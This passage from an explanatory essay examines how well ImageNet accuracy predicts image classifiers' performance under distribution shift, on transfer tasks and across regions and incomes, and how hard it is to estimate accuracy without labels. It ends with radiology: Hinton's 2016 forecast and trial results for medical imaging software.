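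The main exception was detecting breast cancer in patches of tissue. The new images came from a hospital that had supplied no training images and whose slides differed in staining and scanning. Among models that were 95% accurate on familiar images, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each network's accuracy over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures also weakened the link between accuracy on familiar and new images, with an R² of 0.44.

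The paper proves that a line will appear in a simple mathematical setting, where the shift moves the images in a random direction unrelated to how the models work. Images have thousands of dimensions, so a random direction almost never matches the features a model relies on, and the shift hurts all the models in a regular way. The line can break if someone uses knowledge of the models to choose the direction. Moving to a hospital where a shortcut is missing may be more like the second case, because it removes a cue that some models depend on and others don't.

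### Retraining for a different task

Most developers take a network already trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own images. They need to know whether a network with a better ImageNet score makes a better starting point.

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were usually more accurate on other image collections too. They fine-tuned 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on each of 12 other collections, including pictures of food, birds, pets, cars and aircraft. The correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its average accuracy on the new tasks was 0.96. It was 0.99 when they left the network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output.

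The 0.99 correlation between ImageNet scores and performance on other tasks depended on the researchers retraining every network with the same settings. When they used versions that other groups had published, the correlation was low and could have been due to chance. Some developers had used training tricks that raised the ImageNet score by less than one percentage point but made the networks' features worse for other tasks. That loss was about as large as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks.

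The study also separated the effect of a network's design from the effect of training it on ImageNet. On pictures of cars, the best network reached 93.3% accuracy when it had first been trained on ImageNet and 92.7% when it started from random settings. On aircraft, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%. For these tasks, ImageNet had helped researchers find a good design, but training a network on ImageNet pictures first added almost nothing.

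Five years later, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, got much less encouraging results on images collected for a practical purpose. They fine-tuned 19 networks on six such tasks and adjusted the training settings for each. For the networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet, the table gives the average gain on each task, on a scale from 0 to 100, for every ten extra points on ImageNet.

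| Task | Gain for ten more points on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope pictures | 2.9 |
| Animals in camera-trap pictures (familiar cameras) | 1.1 |
| Melanoma | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.2 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| Land use in satellite pictures | 0.0 |

Progress up to about 70% had been more useful, since the trends were much clearer when the researchers included the oldest networks.

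The trend was flat for the satellite pictures because nearly every network was more than 98.5% accurate, which left little room for improvement. It was also flat for the eye photographs, but those results could still improve. The winner of a public competition on the photographs had reached 0.936 on a scale of agreement with clinicians, where 1 is perfect. Fang and colleagues improved their results by working on the task itself. Using larger pictures, extra data and more varied training, they raised a ResNet-50 to 0.896, at least 0.03 above their original models. A deeper network with a better ImageNet score reached 0.890 with the same changes.

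### Why the two studies disagree

Kornblith was an author of both studies, so a simple mistake in method is unlikely to explain the different results. The later team repeated the earlier experiment on CIFAR-10 with their own set-up and again found a strong correlation. They ruled out the number of categories, the amount of training data and the size of the networks as explanations. The narrow range of scores can't be the whole reason either, because the 2018 networks covered a similar range.

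The most likely reason is where the pictures came from. The pictures in all 12 collections in the 2018 study came from the web, often through keyword searches, as ImageNet's did. The six practical collections differed more from ImageNet by a standard measure of visual difference. This doesn't explain every result, though. Microscope pictures of proteins look nothing like ImageNet's pictures and benefited the most, while photographs of cassava leaves look much more like them and hardly benefited.

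Neither study contradicts *Accuracy on the Line*, which compared scores on one task in two places. A score on familiar camera-trap pictures can help to rank camera-trap classifiers at new sites, even if an ImageNet score is little help in choosing which network to start from. Fang and colleagues found that, on four of their six tasks, a network's average result on the other practical tasks predicted its rank better than its ImageNet score did. This suggests that a benchmark made of practical tasks could help in choosing a network.

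### Regions and incomes

Averages can improve while a gap between groups grows. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models on Dollar Street, the household photographs on which commercial services had done worse in poorer homes. They also used GeoDE, which has 61,000 photographs of everyday objects from six world regions.

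For each extra point on ImageNet, models gained about 1.4 points on a set of harder benchmarks (sketches, artworks and objects in odd positions) but only about 0.5 points on Dollar Street, which shows household objects. From the weakest model to the strongest, accuracy rose by 63 points on the harder benchmarks, 34 on GeoDE and 19 on Dollar Street. Researchers who tracked progress on the harder benchmarks would therefore have greatly overestimated progress on household objects.

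Richards and colleagues also reported that the gap in accuracy between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. Some of that difference was inevitable, because a model that recognises almost nothing has almost no gap. Competent models differed less, with an average gap of 14.5 points for the ResNet family and a gap of 17.0 points for the best version of CLIP. Accuracy rose in both regions, but at about half the rate in Africa as in Europe. On GeoDE, better ImageNet scores were not associated with a wider or narrower gap.

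Later and larger models have not closed the gap. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) varied the size of the training collection while keeping the total amount of training the same. With a billion different examples, its largest model recognised 32.3% of objects from the poorest homes on Dollar Street and 64.5% from the richest. With a hundred billion, the figures were 34.1% and 66.1%, leaving the gap at about 32 points.

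The models in *SigLIP 2* (2025) scored 91% to 95% on GeoDE but only 50% to 55% on Dollar Street, so how much work seems to remain depends on the collection used. Dollar Street labels things by their use, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

Richards and colleagues had more success with a small amount of suitable data. They took a network trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer, which turns features into labels, on some of the Dollar Street photographs. Accuracy on the remaining photographs rose from 23% to 77%, and the regional gap fell from 17.1 points to 5.5. The network must have learned Dollar Street's way of labelling as well as its objects, so the result on GeoDE, which was not used in training, is better evidence. Accuracy there rose from 65% to 77%, and the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6. The network's features evidently already held much of the information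 needed to recognise these objects.

### Choosing a model in 2025 and 2026

Recent results mostly support the less encouraging of the two fine-tuning studies. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) compared 46 modern networks on nine ecology tasks, such as identifying plankton, pressed plants and individual beluga whales. ImageNet accuracy accounted for 34% of the variation in average results. AIMv2, a general model, scored 86.7% on ImageNet and 36.9 on the ecology tasks, while BioCLIP 2, a specialist biology model, scored 80.0% and 41.7.

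Among networks scoring above 75% on ImageNet, Stevens put the rank correlation between ImageNet and ecology scores at 0.42. He estimated that, of two such networks, the one with the better ImageNet score would do worse on ecology about 30% of the time. He calculated this as half of one minus the correlation, a formula that is exact for a different kind of rank correlation. If both sets of scores roughly follow bell curves, the share is closer to 36%. The correlation is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.65, but choosing by ImageNet score still seems better than choosing at random.

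In another recent test, an updated network with a higher ImageNet score did worse on other images. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 network designs that the software library PyTorch offers in an older and a newer version, where the newer version always has the higher ImageNet score. For one of them, a RegNet, the update raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7%, but the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the network's features fell from 40.4% to 23.0% on aircraft and from 54.0% to 40.5% on cars. This looks like the problem with training tricks that the 2018 study had found.

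The team proposed a different way to choose between versions of a network. Inside a network, the pictures of one category form a cloud of points, and training for a high score can squash these clouds until they hold little information beyond what the original categories require. The researchers measured the clouds using only ImageNet pictures and predicted that the version with the less squashed clouds would do better on new tasks. They were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing by ImageNet score was right in 37%. The two methods disagreed in almost all of these comparisons, so the percentages are not independent.

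Chou and colleagues also reported limits to the method. The older versions lost their advantage once the whole network was fine-tuned for long enough. When the categories stayed the same and only the picture quality changed, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. As in the earlier studies, a score was a better guide to performance on the same task under new conditions than on a new task.

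### Predicting failure before deployment

A hospital with a model and unlabelled X-rays would like to know how accurate the model will be on them. Several methods are designed to estimate this from the model's confidence in its answers. One sets a confidence threshold using familiar images, on which the model's accuracy is known. If the model is right on 90% of those images, the threshold is set so that 90% of its answers on them lie above it. If only 70% of its answers on the new images lie above the same threshold, the method predicts 70% accuracy.

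*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 models and 29 collections. It counted a method as effective if its ranking of the models had a rank correlation above 0.7 with the correct ranking. Nine of the ten were effective on CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial damage such as blur, but none was effective on either of two camera-trap collections, one of them from the cameras in the American Southwest.

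The methods did worst where a shortcut was involved. On chest X-rays of sick women, the group on which the researchers expected models to do worst, six of the ten methods ranked the models roughly backwards. A model that has learned a shortcut can be confident and wrong, so high confidence doesn't mean it is right. As a check, Yu and colleagues tried five of the methods on groups defined only by the kind of object in the picture, with no strong shortcut. Those methods mostly worked.

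Newer methods estimate average accuracy quite well, but not the figures a clinic most needs, such as sensitivity. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adjusted confidence scores separately for each category, because models tend to be overconfident about common categories and underconfident about rare ones. Across three tasks, including skin lesions from different clinics, its estimates were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points for accuracy and 15.8 for sensitivity, so a skin classifier with an estimated sensitivity of 90% might well miss a quarter of the cancers.

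Doctors' labels still give a much better estimate. If a hospital checks 300 confirmed cases and the model catches 90% of them, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way. But at a prevalence of 1%, the hospital would need about 30,000 X-rays to find that many cases. This is why researchers keep looking for alternatives. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, published in August 2026, proposes another. According to the paper, the performance of chest X-ray models varies widely between institutions, and nobody can know it in advance without local labels. The paper's method is meant only to rank the candidate models.

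### What the comparison with people was worth

*Accuracy on the Line* notes that people do about equally well on the original CIFAR-10 pictures and the remade ones, while models are less accurate on the remade ones. A model that narrowly beats people on the original pictures could therefore do worse than them on new ones, even though the task is the same.

Some critics think the comparison was flawed from the start because a score on ImageNet can't stand for visual ability in general. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compared benchmarks like ImageNet to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world. They questioned the benchmarks' construct validity, or whether they measure what people say they measure. Shared tests began in the 1980s with narrow jobs such as transcribing speech, where a good score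 meant that a program did the job. But no one can list everything there is to see, so ImageNet's makers chose categories and pictures that were available.

Raji and colleagues did not deny that benchmarks are useful. Their argument is strong against claims of "human-level vision" but weaker against a narrow claim such as "grades clear retina photographs as well as a specialist", which is almost exactly the claim the Thai trial supported.

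In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines should distinguish what each can do from what each does in a particular test. Psychologists already make this distinction when studying people and animals, since a child may fail a reasoning test because the instructions were confusing. Researchers can make the comparisons fairer by giving machines human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each.

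Many of the second annotator's errors on ImageNet came from overlooking a category on the list, which has little to do with sight, so a fairer test would have raised the human score. It would also have to account for pictures with more than one plausible label, which make up about a fifth of ImageNet by one estimate cited in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). On those pictures, a model can gain points by learning which of two correct answers the labellers tended to choose, but a person new to the collection has no way to know this.

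Fairer tests can also make machines look worse. If people and models had both been asked to name a cow on a beach, or to say when a photograph was too blurred to judge, the 2017 models would probably have done much worse than on ImageNet.

Others defend the scores as a record of real progress. Fang and colleagues, despite their results, suspected that most methods that help on ImageNet are useful for some practical tasks, and called it a successful benchmark in that sense. The evidence supports this view for the early years, when CNNs replaced much weaker methods and accuracy rose almost everywhere, but less so for the later gains. Classifiers did not suddenly become more useful when their error fell below 5.1%, which was one person's error rate on a benchmark that was already becoming less informative about tasks outside the web.

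### Radiology ten years after Hinton's forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known prediction based on such progress. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The ten years in the forecast have passed, and hospitals still want more radiologists. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology that year, 4% more than the year before. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than when the forecast was made. This growth came even though American regulators had cleared more than 700 radiology models for sale, by Mousa's count.

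Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Part of the delay is technical. The chest X-ray product that researchers tested in Turkey and Bulgaria had very different false alarm rates from one hospital to the next. Most products also detect only a few conditions, so a hospital that dismissed its radiologists would need software for everything else a scan might show, including diseases so rare that few training images exist.

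Better classifiers would not remove the legal obstacles. Regulators have cleared most of these products to assist a doctor, so a doctor still has to read the scan. Mousa also found that some malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses made by software alone. A hospital that has to pay for both the software and the radiologist has less reason to buy the software, however accurate it is.

Many jobs would have survived even without those rules, because radiologists do more than read scans. Mousa cited a study in which they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Suppose that software had taken over all the interpretation in 2016, and that the number of scans had then grown by 5% a year. After ten years, the remaining work would have needed about 4% more radiologists than before ($0.64 \times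 1.05^{10} \approx 1.04$). On these assumptions, Hinton's forecast about jobs would have failed even if his forecast about images had come true immediately. The number of radiologists is therefore poor evidence about how well software reads scans.

Trials that measure patient outcomes are a better check, and their results are mixed. In the English trial of chest X-ray software, radiologists reported sooner, but patients did not clearly get a lung cancer diagnosis any earlier. Results were better in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, software scored one group's mammograms for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones. Screening in that group detected 29% more cancers than standard screening, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

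Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore counted the cancers found between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed. Its final results, published in January 2026, showed 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but it was enough to show that the software did no worse, which is what the trial was designed to test. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram.
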